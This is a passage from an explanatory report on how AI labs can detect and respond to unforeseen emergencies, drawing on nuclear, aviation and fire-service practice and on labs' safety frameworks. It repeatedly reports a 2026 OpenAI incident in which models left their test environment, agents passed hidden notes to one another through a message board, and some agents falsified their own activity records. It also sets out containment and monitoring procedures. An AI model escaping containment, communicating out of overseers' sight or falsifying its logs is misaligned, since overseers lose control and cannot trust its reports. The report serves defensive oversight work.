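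One person, the incident commander, sets the objectives and is responsible for the whole response. If the response grows, the commander can appoint section chiefs. The operations chief directs the people fighting the fire, while the planning chief collects information and works out what may happen next. The logistics chief finds equipment and food, and a finance chief tracks costs. A safety officer can stop any unsafe act immediately. Each person reports to only one supervisor, and each supervisor directs between three and seven people, ideally about five. If everyone in charge of others directs five people, a commander can direct 155 people through three levels (5 + 25 + 125).

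The first qualified person to arrive takes command and fills every role she has not handed to someone else. A small fire may never need a planning chief, and the structure shrinks again as the work ends. A more senior person does not take command automatically on arrival. When command changes, the outgoing commander briefs the new one, preferably face to face, and they announce the change so that nobody takes orders from two people.

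In a lab, the on-call engineer would be in command overnight. She might ask one colleague to stop the runs and another, as planning chief, to find out what staff already knew about the test. At OpenAI in early July, a planning chief might have found the people who responded on 27 June. But incident command starts only when someone declares an incident. Nobody did on 27 June, so a better command structure would not have helped that day.

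### How firefighters combine structure and improvisation

Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts, a member of the Berkeley group that studied aircraft carriers, examined how one fire department used the system. In a 2001 article in the *Academy of Management Journal*, based on interviews, observation and documents, they argued that a highly formal system could be flexible because its users kept changing its structure. They identified four ways of doing so:

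- **Structure elaborating:** commanders add roles as the incident grows, starting with whoever is there.
- **Role switching:** people move into new positions, and drop old ones, as needs change.
- **Authority migrating:** decisions move to whoever has the relevant expertise, while the formal ranks stay the same.
- **System resetting:** when the approach is failing, the commander pulls people back and starts again with a different plan.

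The department also let firefighters use tools in unusual ways or depart from a routine, provided that this served the commander's objectives and did not endanger other crews. It discouraged unauthorised solo action, which firefighters call "freelancing". Crews also tried to maintain a shared understanding of the fire, because a clever improvisation in one part of a building can kill someone in another.

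System resetting is the most useful of the four for an AI lab. After OpenAI's 5 July outage, for example, a reset would have included asking whether the tests still made sense.

Bigley and Roberts gave a plausible account of how structure and improvisation can support each other, but they studied only one department and, like the carrier researchers, had no comparison group.

### Criticism outside the fire service

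Dick Buck, Joseph Trainor and Benigno Aguirre examined how federal search-and-rescue teams used incident command in nine disasters. They concluded in 2006 that incident command works best when the people involved already belong to a community, when the task is fairly routine for them, and when few new groups or volunteers appear during the response. Fire departments work under these conditions, but large disasters often lack them. Jessica Jensen and William Waugh observed in 2014 that researchers still knew little about how well the system worked, although US policy had required its use for a decade.

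Technology companies have adopted parts of incident command. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes Google's version, which has a commander, separate people for repairs and communication, and an explicit handover. It suits outages, which happen often enough to give staff practice. An escaped model is harder to handle because the response might involve security staff, researchers, lawyers and an outside company who have never worked together. A lab can reduce this problem by also using incident command for minor faults, with people from research as well as infrastructure, so that the roles are familiar before a serious event.

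### Why a few responses can cover many surprises

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proposed a general limit on control, the law of requisite variety, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Under this law, a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. Suppose 12 things can go wrong, staff have three responses, and any one response leads to a different result for each disturbance. However well staff choose, the 12 disturbances will lead to at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 different results. If only one result is acceptable, staff need 12 responses.

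An organisation with one procedure for each named accident will therefore fail once more kinds of accident occur than it has procedures for. It can add responses by keeping portable pumps and training people to improvise. It can also look for responses to which Ashby's assumption does not apply, because they have the same result whatever went wrong. Emergency cooling water, for example, helps after either a broken pipe or a stuck valve. Farley's first three functions needed only ten restoration procedures in total, however many causes were possible. Halting a test is an even broader response, since it works whatever made the program misbehave.

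Nancy Leveson, one of the MIT engineers who criticised both Perrow and the Berkeley group, treats safety as a problem of control with feedback. In her view, accidents happen when controls fail to keep a system out of dangerous states, so investigators should look beyond the part that broke. Dobbe, who applies her work to AI, lists four things a controller needs: a goal that includes safety limits, a way to act on the system, a way to observe it, and an accurate model of how it behaves. The operators at Three Mile Island could act but had a wrong model of what the water was doing. The operators at Daiichi knew the cores needed water but could barely observe or act on the system. OpenAI's leaders could have stopped the tests but did not know what some of their staff had observed.

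Dobbe also lists four kinds of control error, and the cases above include an example of each:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| An unsafe action | Three Mile Island's operators cut back the cooling water |
| A missing action | OpenAI's responders let the test run on 27 June |
| An action at the wrong time | Daiichi's operators switched off one cooling system before its replacement was ready |
| An action that ends too soon or lasts too long | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests two days after the outage |

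These categories are broad enough to fit almost any accident in hindsight, so a good fit is not evidence for the theory. They are more useful before an accident, when a lab can ask of each safeguard who would act, what that person could see, and how they would know the action had worked.

### An illustrative procedure for an AI lab

The following procedure illustrates the symptom-based approach. No lab is known to use it, and the time limits are examples. It applies when a model under test is acting outside its permitted environment and nobody knows why. Responders work down the table in order and treat "don't know" as "no", because a missing reading is itself a sign of trouble.

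| Function to protect | Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to stop the model | Can staff halt the run from an account that the model could never reach? | Disconnect the machines by hand |
| Isolation | Has all traffic out of the test environment stopped? | Block every outgoing connection, including those of tests that share its services |
| Secrets and weights | Are the passwords, keys and model weights within reach of the run still secure? | Cancel the keys and lock the weights |
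| Evidence | Are copies of the logs and memory stored where the model cannot change them? | Make copies before anyone deletes or rebuilds anything |
| Outsiders' safety | Do the owners of every outside system that the model may have touched know? | Contact them |

Four rules go with the table:

- **Who may halt work:** Anyone who can see the run may halt it without asking. Only the incident commander may let it continue, and she has to write down why.
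- **If nobody answers:** After 10 minutes without a reply to the alert, an automatic system blocks outgoing connections and freezes the run.
- **Whom to notify:** The security and safety staff on duty hear at once, and an executive from outside the project within an hour. Owners of affected outside systems hear within four hours, even if the cause is still unknown.
- **When to restart:** Someone has explained why the model left its environment, and a person outside the project accepts the explanation. The commander has read every earlier alert about the test and spoken to the people who handled it. Staff have closed the route everywhere it exists. If nobody can explain the behaviour, the test may resume only with less access than before.

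Suppose an engineer sees at 2 a.m. that a test is connecting to an address she doesn't recognise. The cause could be an intruder, a faulty setting or the model itself. Under event-based procedures, she would have to decide whether this was a security incident, an outage or misaligned behaviour, each of which may belong to a different team. Under symptom-based procedures, she only has to notice that traffic is leaving the test environment, and she can block it before anyone knows the cause.

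The 10-minute limit is stricter than the 30 minutes in OpenAI's new response protocol. The right limit depends on how fast a model could do harm, so a lab should review it with each new model.

These rules would have stopped OpenAI's test on 27 June, but, like OpenAI's own new triggers, they were written with hindsight. A model that did harm within its permitted environment, for instance by hiding a flaw in code it was supposed to write, would not trigger them, so a lab would need similar procedures for a few other functions, such as the integrity of its own software.

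### False alarms, the cost of halts and lost evidence

Even a good monitor for rare events raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a lab runs 10,000 tests a month and a model leaves its environment in five of them. A monitor that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless tests will raise about 4.5 true alarms and 100 false ones, so only about one alarm in 23 is real.

Halting may still be worthwhile. If a halt costs $50,000 and prevents an escape that would cost $50 million, it pays for itself whenever the chance of a real escape is above one in 1,000. At one in 23, the expected saving is more than 40 times the cost of the halt. These figures are invented, but when an escape would cost far more than a halt, responders should often stop a test that is probably harmless. They may find this hard, because about 22 of every 23 halts will look like a waste of time afterwards.

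People who see that many false alarms tend to stop believing them. A lab can respond as Farley's designers did, by requiring several readings for the most drastic step and leaving staff some discretion over mild warnings. But it should not wait for a second sign if both signs depend on the same monitor. It can also start with a less disruptive step, such as blocking a test's outgoing connections for ten minutes, and end the run later if necessary. Halting a large training run is more expensive because thousands of chips stand idle, so the lab should decide in advance who bears that cost. A research lead whose own budget pays for every halt has a reason to discourage halts.

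Stopping a model can itself be dangerous. If customers rely on the model to run a hospital's scheduling or defend a network, a sudden halt could hurt people. The illustrative procedure covers only tests. For a model in use, the lab would need a safe fallback, such as an older model or human staff, before it could make stopping the default.

A halt can also destroy evidence. A computer's working memory is erased when it loses power, and it may hold the only record of what a program was doing. Where possible, responders should block the network first, then freeze the run, copy its memory and files, and only then shut it down. The copies must be stored where agents cannot alter them, since some of OpenAI's agents had falsified their own activity records. If the model can still reach other systems after the network block, responders should stop it immediately, even if that destroys evidence,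 because preventing harm to another victim matters more than a complete investigation.

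## Simulator experiments and exercises with surprise events

Symptom-based procedures are supposed to work even when operators cannot say what has gone wrong. *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, examined how much operators still have to work out for themselves. The researchers designed accidents that the procedures did not fully cover and ran them on training simulators at two nuclear plants. Up to 11 crews from each plant, usually of five people, took part during their regular retraining. Most crews faced two accidents, which gave 38 cases. The researchers filmed the crews and noted any actions that were not in the written procedures.

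### What nuclear crews had to work out

In the first accident, water leaked from the reactor's high-pressure cooling circuit into a low-pressure system. The early alarms suggested an ordinary leak inside the containment building, because a relief valve sent some of the water to a tank there, which burst. At one plant, the procedure included a step to try to find and isolate the leak, but no instructions for doing so. The other plant had a procedure for this kind of leak, but several crews could not reach it. They moved between procedures by checking instrument readings at set steps, and the symptoms that would have sent them to the right one did not appear at the right moment.

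In the second accident, the steam generators lost their water supply and a relief valve leaked although its indicator showed it as closed, much as at Three Mile Island. The procedures covered the loss of water but not the leaking valve. Pressure was falling, but the crews were also cooling the reactor, which could have explained the early drop.

Most crews found the leaks. Some did well by departing from the procedures. At one plant, crews that had restored the water supply returned to an earlier procedure with steps that would have cut it off again. Most saw the problem, talked it over and skipped those steps.

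Crews had more difficulty when the procedure left a decision to them in vague terms. A caution said they might have to start the emergency cooling by hand "if conditions degrade". Most did not realise this gave them a choice, and they waited until conditions were bad enough to meet a more explicit criterion. If a lab tells staff they "may pause a run if concerned", they could likewise wait for a more explicit criterion.

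In about one case in ten, the crew failed to identify the source of the problem. With so few cases, the true rate for accidents this difficult could be from about 3% to 25%. The procedures would eventually have led these crews to prevent serious damage to the core, but the plant would have been in a worse state by then.

### How the stronger crews shared the work

During the first accident, crews had to find the leak and cool the reactor quickly. Some split up, and one group looked for the leak while the other continued with the procedures. The crews that split up reached the cooling procedure in 33 minutes on average, compared with 52 minutes for crews that switched back and forth between the two jobs. The comparison includes only 16 crews, and they chose their own way of working, so the faster crews may have been better to begin with. Splitting up worked only if both groups told the supervisor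 before taking any major step.

Roth and colleagues also observed a crew in which one member knew that the tank had burst but did not tell the others, and the crew identified the problem late. At the first plant, when a crew replaced a poor explanation of the leak with a better one, the better one came from a different person. In another session, four of the five crew members already knew the scenario and had to stay passive, leaving only one active member. The crew had not found the leaking valve when the exercise ended. This is a single case, but a lab with one engineer on call at night has a similar arrangement.

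The researchers rated each crew's teamwork, and the crews that solved the problem scored higher for communication, coordination and adaptability. It has been hard to show such a link between teamwork and results in trials of crew resource management. The ratings are weak evidence for the link, though, because one researcher gave them all and judged adaptability partly by how quickly a crew spotted the problem.

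### Pilots who knew what was coming

Airline pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators, often knowing which one they will face. Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested how well this practice prepares pilots. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a news release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, they put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched the training, but pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies appeared in an unfamiliar way.

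The pilots still knew the correct responses, since they had just used them. Geven's explanation was that ordinary drills give no practice in recognising an emergency in its many possible forms. A lab could have the same problem if its staff practised shutting down a test only after an instructor told them that a model had escaped.

### Whether varied practice helps

Dutch researchers tested a remedy on 20 airline pilots in a simulator that behaved like a small twin-propeller aircraft, which most of them did not normally fly. All 20 spent about half an hour practising the same kinds of engine and rudder failure. Ten knew in advance what would fail and repeated nearly identical runs. For the other ten, the researchers mixed up the failures and changed the timing, the wind and the side of the aircraft affected. At the start of each pair of runs, they told these pilots only that something would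 go wrong.

The main test combined failures in a new way at an unfamiliar airport. One engine slowly lost power, then the rudder lost most of its effect. Pilots could land safely if they understood how uneven engine power affects an aircraft at low speed, something both groups had practised. In a separate test, the speed indicator gave false readings, a problem neither group had practised.

| Result | Predictable practice | Varied practice |
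|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway after the new combination of failures | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Lost control in flight | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| How easy the failures were to understand (1–5) | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Average time to identify the faulty speed indicator | 136 seconds | 118 seconds (could be chance) |

Chance alone would produce a gap in landings this large less than one time in 100. But the study was small, and the researchers moved three pilots between groups to balance experience, so the assignment was not fully random. The test also came soon after the practice, so the study does not show how long the benefit lasts.

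The speed indicator result is the most relevant to unforeseen events. Varied practice helped pilots apply a principle they had learned to a new situation, but it did not clearly make them better at handling surprises in general. The test had so few pilots that it could have missed a modest benefit. Based on this evidence, a lab that varies its drills on escaped agents should not expect them to prepare staff for a model that hides flaws in code.

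The group with varied practice also took longer to identify several of the failures during training, so a manager who judged the courses by how smoothly the sessions went would have chosen the worse one.

Another approach is to train people to handle the surprise itself. *Startle Effect Management*, a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) for the European aviation regulator, trained 40 volunteer pilots from the airline KLM in one session to use a simple technique when startled. Afterwards they were better at gathering information following an unexpected event. Classroom teaching combined with simulator coaching worked better than classroom teaching alone, but the researchers thought pilots would need more repetition for the technique to stay effective. KLM helped develop the technique and supplied the scale for judging it, so an independent test would be more convincing.

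The research is still thin overall. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review for the US aviation regulator, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) judged a formal meta-analysis impossible. They argued that crews will need to solve some problems themselves because checklists cannot keep up with the growing number of states an advanced aircraft can be in. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* supports training with varied, unexpected scenarios, but lists the effect of pilots' experience among the questions needing further research.

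### The pre-mortem and its 30%

An organisation can also look for possible surprises on paper. In a pre-mortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, a team about to start a project imagines that the project has already failed badly. Each member writes down reasons for the failure, and the team uses the lists to revise its plan. The exercise makes it easier to voice doubts, because everyone has been asked to assume the project failed and explain why.

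Supporters often say that premortems improve foresight by 30%. The figure comes from Klein's 2007 Harvard Business Review article, *Performing a Project Premortem*. Citing a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, the article says that imagining an event has already occurred increases people's "ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

Collins's *The premortem* describes a 1989 study in which people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so if a team lists 13 reasons instead of ten, the extra three could all be wrong.

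Later studies suggest that a pre-mortem changes what people think more than what they do. In three preregistered studies and a pilot, with a total of 2,345 participants, psychologists found that it reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success, but did not make participants more likely to act to improve their results. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, who were making video games over a year. The teams came up with an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons concerned games that were too complex, but few teams simplified their designs.

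EFCOG, a group of US Department of Energy contractors, reviewed 39 pre-mortems from almost eight years of projects at the Savannah River nuclear site and judged them very favourably. However, the contractors were assessing a practice from their own industry, and finding more risks does not necessarily prevent more failures. A pre-mortem is worth an hour before a risky test, provided that somebody has the authority to change the test in response.

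### Working back from ruin

Banks use a related method called the reverse stress test, which international banking supervisors recommended after the 2008 financial crisis. The bank starts by assuming it has failed and works back to the events that could cause this, whereas in an ordinary stress test it picks a shock and calculates the loss.

Suppose a bank has $8 billion of capital and loses $0.4 billion for every 1% fall in house prices. In an ordinary test with a 10% fall, the bank loses $4 billion and passes. In a reverse test, the bank calculates that a 20% fall would use up all its capital. Its managers then have to ask what could cause such a fall, what else would go wrong at the same time, and whether they could do anything about it.

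A lab could start by assuming that a copy of its most capable model is running on computers it does not control. Staff would work back through the accounts, network connections and human decisions that must have failed, and look for a single event that could cause several of those failures. This method is most useful for dangers that analysts have dismissed as too unlikely, because nobody has to agree on a probability before the work begins. It is less useful for dangers that nobody has thought of, because staff have to name the disaster at the start and can only trace it back through routes they can imagine.

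### Exercises for AI emergencies

Governments and research organisations have begun to rehearse AI emergencies, mostly in tabletop exercises, in which people talk through their decisions as a scenario unfolds. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held an exercise in which more than 50 specialists from government and industry responded to a simulated security incident involving an AI system. It held a second that September and used both to write a guide, published in January 2025, on how companies and agencies should share information about such incidents.

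RAND, an American research organisation, has run exercises that more closely resemble a loss of control over AI. In one scenario, players acting as senior US officials respond to a destructive cyberattack without knowing at first whether it was caused by a foreign government, terrorists or an AI system acting by itself. This is a good test of whether officials can protect the public before they know the cause.

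Tabletop exercises can show that two organisations have no way to reach each other, or that nobody has the authority to make a decision. They are a poor test of whether anyone would notice the emergency, because the organisers announce it at the start. At OpenAI, the difficult part was recognising in May and June that something serious was happening.

### What a lab's drills would need

Simulator studies partly share this weakness. The nuclear crews knew they were taking part in research on challenging emergencies, and the Dutch pilots knew during practice that something would fail. Such studies are better at showing how people diagnose a problem than at showing whether they would notice one on an ordinary night after months without trouble.

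A lab can test whether staff notice warning signs by hiding a drill in their normal work. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A lab could plant a harmless note from one AI agent to another in the logs of a test run, then see whether anyone reports it and whether the report reaches someone who can halt the run. Staff may start to assume that real warnings are drills, so the lab should tell them it was a drill only after they have halted the run. A controller who knows about the drill also needs to be on duty to stop the drill if a real incident begins or if responders are about to alert an outside company.

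To test whether teams can handle surprise or only recall a practised response, a lab could copy Casner's design and give each team two versions of the same emergency. In the familiar version, the usual monitor flags a connection to an unknown address. In the altered version, the monitor shows nothing, and the first sign is an email from another company asking about strange logins. A team that stops the run after ten minutes in the familiar version but takes three hours in the altered one has learned to respond to the alarm but not to recognise the danger. Half the teams should get the altered version first, so that practice does not distort the comparison.

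If the people who wrote a lab's procedures also write its exercise scenarios, they will tend to invent emergencies that those procedures cover, and since July 2026 many would probably write about agents leaving messages in a package store. Roth and colleagues avoided part of this problem by looking for accidents that the written steps did not fully cover. A lab could ask people from another lab, a hospital or a power company to do the same, since their blind spots would differ from its own, and keep the scenarios secret from everyone who might be on call.

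A few successful drills would prove little. If a lab's teams failed one surprise drill in ten, as the nuclear crews did, a lab that held four a year would have only a 34% chance of seeing a failure in the first year. It would need 29 drills for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Frequent one-hour drills for single teams are therefore more informative than one large exercise each year. They would also give staff the varied practice that helped the Dutch pilots, as long as each drill differs from the last.

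## What AI labs' safety frameworks and the law require

Staff who face something unexpected, in a drill or a real event, need rules on who may stop a test and whom to tell. Labs publish some of these rules in their frontier safety frameworks, and laws in the European Union, California and New York now build on those frameworks. A framework reliably shows what a lab has promised, but it is weak evidence of what the lab does.

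### How a frontier safety framework works

Most frameworks rest on conditional commitments: if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the lab will apply certain safeguards before it goes further. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research centre GovAI. OpenAI's assessment of its model Astra in 2026 illustrates the four steps:

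1. The lab names a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the top cybersecurity level, Critical, if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.
2. Staff test the model. In August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that it was, the first model to receive this rating.
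3. The rating determines the safeguards. A Critical model needs stronger protection even while it is still in development.
4. Someone signs off. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of its own staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders decide, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse their decision.

The second step is difficult. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials with real participants take so long that more powerful models are available before the results come in.

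Anthropic has also struggled to define the point at which AI automates AI research, a danger it had named years in advance. It used three wordings between February and July 2026. Under the latest, one way to cross the threshold is for AI progress to reach twice its usual rate for reasons that probably include automation. If computing power and better algorithms normally multiply a lab's effective resources by 9 in a year, doubling the rate means multiplying them by 81.

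### What three labs promise about dangers not on the list

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and a page that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December still lists it as current. OpenAI's framework dates from 15 April 2025. The company is rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026). Google DeepMind published version 3 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025.

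| Question | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action on an unlisted danger? | No set trigger; regular Risk Reports must explain how the company chose which risks to assess | OpenAI can add a category if the danger meets five criteria | No set trigger; the company may update safeguards after monitoring released models |
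| Who can halt training or internal use? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; a board committee can overrule them | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" |
| How does the lab record dissent? | Staff feedback on Risk Reports goes to the board; the company documents every report of a breach of the policy | Staff can use a separate policy for raising concerns | No channel described |
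| What is the emergency plan? | None in this document | None in this document; a separate one covers incident response | Little or none |

OpenAI's criteria require a danger to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that it must meet all five. An unforeseen danger will usually not be measurable, because nobody has built a test for it. OpenAI keeps a second list, called Research Categories, for dangers that do not yet meet these criteria. That list includes long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, which come close to what OpenAI's agents did in July. Putting a danger on the list leads to more research but does not oblige anyone to stop a run.

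Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by people or models. This is its most useful provision for unforeseen events, because the search could find something nobody had listed. But the plan is one of the company's public goals, which it distinguishes from hard commitments.

In all three frameworks, people near the top of the company decide whether to halt. This suits a release that managers can discuss for weeks, but the frameworks do not cover whether an on-call engineer may stop a run. Labs may well have internal rules for this, such as those in OpenAI's new protocol for misaligned behaviour, but outsiders cannot check them.

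Under the policy, Anthropic's staff can report concerns anonymously, and to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board receives a summary of the reports every quarter, and the company promises not to retaliate or to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. However, the channel is for breaches of the policy. An engineer who notices agents leaving notes for one another has not seen a breach, so she might reasonably conclude that the channel does not cover what she saw.

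Emergency plans are missing from these frameworks partly because the companies put such material in other documents. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised internal procedures for incidents, including pausing training, but version 3.4 has no such passage. Anthropic and OpenAI each now keep a second document for regulators. Anthropic's dates from December 2025. OpenAI (2026) announced its own, which covers incident response, on 28 May, about two days after an internal team first saw agents using the message board.

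A framework also depends on the people who apply it, and disbanding their team would not change its text. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) included "a public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

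Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic added that ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade others of the danger, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might not be able to build the strongest safeguards alone. For example, RAND judged in a report that protecting a model's weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible".

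The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. For models that cross the threshold for automated research, it still requires Anthropic to delay if the company has a clear lead, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. Under the policy, the company would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company did pause the general release of new advanced models in late November.

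Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a published list of safety goals and a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The reports also cover unreleased models that Anthropic uses internally, if these pose significantly greater risks than earlier models.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the change because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise, they thought, would have drawn scrutiny that an alarming report will not. They also feared that other companies would weaken their commitments without adding transparency. Anthropic would still set its own goals, judge its own progress and choose what to redact. It must seek an outside review only if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and leaves out important information.

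Williams and Freund became more positive after studying the details. A footnote in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy already let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. A promise to pause also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They concluded that openly dropping a promise was better than keeping one the company would not follow.

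Anthropic says this revision followed both new safety findings and competitors' moves, the two causes Barkett and colleagues would want to distinguish. Later versions expanded external oversight but reduced staff access to reports. In April, Anthropic allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose its directors, to demand an external review of any Risk Report. In July, it stopped sharing fully unredacted reports with all regular staff and promised only that at least 200 employees would see them.

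The old promise would have done little about an unforeseen event, because it depended on named thresholds. The reports on internal models may do more, since the Hugging Face break-in mostly involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release. But these reports appear only every few months, so they cannot replace having someone watch a test as it runs.

### How 12 companies' frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the published frameworks of 12 companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 criteria, from 0% (no mention) to 100%, and weighted the four groups of criteria equally. One researcher scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest, then two more checked the results for consistency. They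 read only the frameworks, and Anthropic's score is for the 2025 version of its framework.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median score was 18%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so scores are low partly because companies have not adopted what others already promise.

| Criterion | Result |
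|---|---|
| Finding previously unknown risks | 9 of 12 scored 0%; nobody scored above 10% |
| Risk culture | 8 of 12 scored 10% or lower; NVIDIA scored highest, at 75% |
| Speaking up | Anthropic and G42 scored 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%; most others scored 10% or lower |
| Internal audit | 7 of 12 scored 0%; Microsoft scored highest, at 50% |

The low scores for unknown risks matter most here, because few of these companies have promised to look for dangers outside their lists. The risk culture scores are harder to interpret. NVIDIA scored 75% for promising to build risk awareness into engineers' daily work, interview teams about early warning signs and hold regular safety drills. Anthropic and xAI each scored 50%, Anthropic for compulsory information security training and xAI for saying that it may survey employees. OpenAI scored 25% for speaking up, because its framework refers to a whistleblower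 policy but includes no promise to protect people from retaliation.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it writes down. xAI, for example, released its model Grok 4 without the safety document that its framework had led readers to expect. The scores also measure whether a promise exists, not whether it is good, so a lab could earn credit for a threshold it had set far too high. The researchers also made judgement calls, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third.

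OpenAI scored 90% in the study both for its Safety Advisory Group and for its board committee, yet news of the message board did not reach the leaders who needed it. Companies score well for clear decisions at the top, but the study's criteria can't show whether bad news reaches a company's leaders.

The scores are more useful for tracking changes in one company's promises. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies. The August version says only that the company "may" do so, and xAI did not explain the change.

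### The three lines model and internal audit

Banks and insurers often organise risk management in three lines. Operating teams, which at an AI lab would include researchers running a test, manage the risks they create. A separate risk function advises and challenges those teams. Internal auditors check the work of both and report directly to the board, so that senior managers cannot suppress their findings.

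Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, recommended this model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*. He argued that it could expose risks that each team assumes another is handling, and give the board a source of information besides management. In a 2023 paper on internal audit, he added that auditors could be a contact point for whistleblowers. He conceded that there was little empirical evidence for these benefits, that auditors cost money and slow work down, and that much depends on whether they are able and willing to find fault.

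Many banks used the "three lines of defence" system before the 2008 financial crisis, and a British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that it had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". The commission found that staff in risk and audit roles had lacked the status to challenge the people making money. NASA's safety staff were in a similarly weak position because the programmes they checked paid them.

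Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer does not fit neatly into any one line of defense. The officer approves development and deployment decisions, oversees compliance with the policy and can receive reports of violations. Letting staff report violations to other people reduces this conflict of interest, but a full-time auditor with no part in releases would reduce it further.

At OpenAI, a risk function could have required the responders of 27 June to explain in writing why the test should continue. Internal auditors usually work over weeks or months, so they would probably have been too slow to affect that decision. But they could have picked ten closed alerts a month and asked who had heard about each one, which would have given them some chance of discovering, before it mattered, how news of alerts got lost.

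### What outside auditors would examine

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders should verify the labs' safety claims using confidential information. They want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including how it uses models internally and how managers make safety decisions. The auditors would read governance records and interview staff as well as test models.

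The proposal bases how often auditors check something on how fast it changes. They would assess governance and safety culture periodically and in depth, review major events such as releases and serious incidents when they happen, and monitor fast-changing software automatically. The evidence from aircraft carriers and hospitals fits the assumption that culture changes slowly, although it may change faster at a fast-growing lab.

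Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that an audit can provide. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. They recommend the second level, which gives auditors more access to confidential information and a broader view of the company, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

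Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether those procedures worked. Such a review would miss a culture problem like the one on the Snorre A platform. Auditors would learn more by choosing several real warnings and tracing each from the first person who noticed the problem to the final decision.

Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI contributed to both the auditing proposal and the 12-company study, so the two support each other less than they may appear to.

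### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, but the act applies to all five companies. In the US, California has SB 53 and New York has the RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended in 2026 to follow California's law more closely.

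| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
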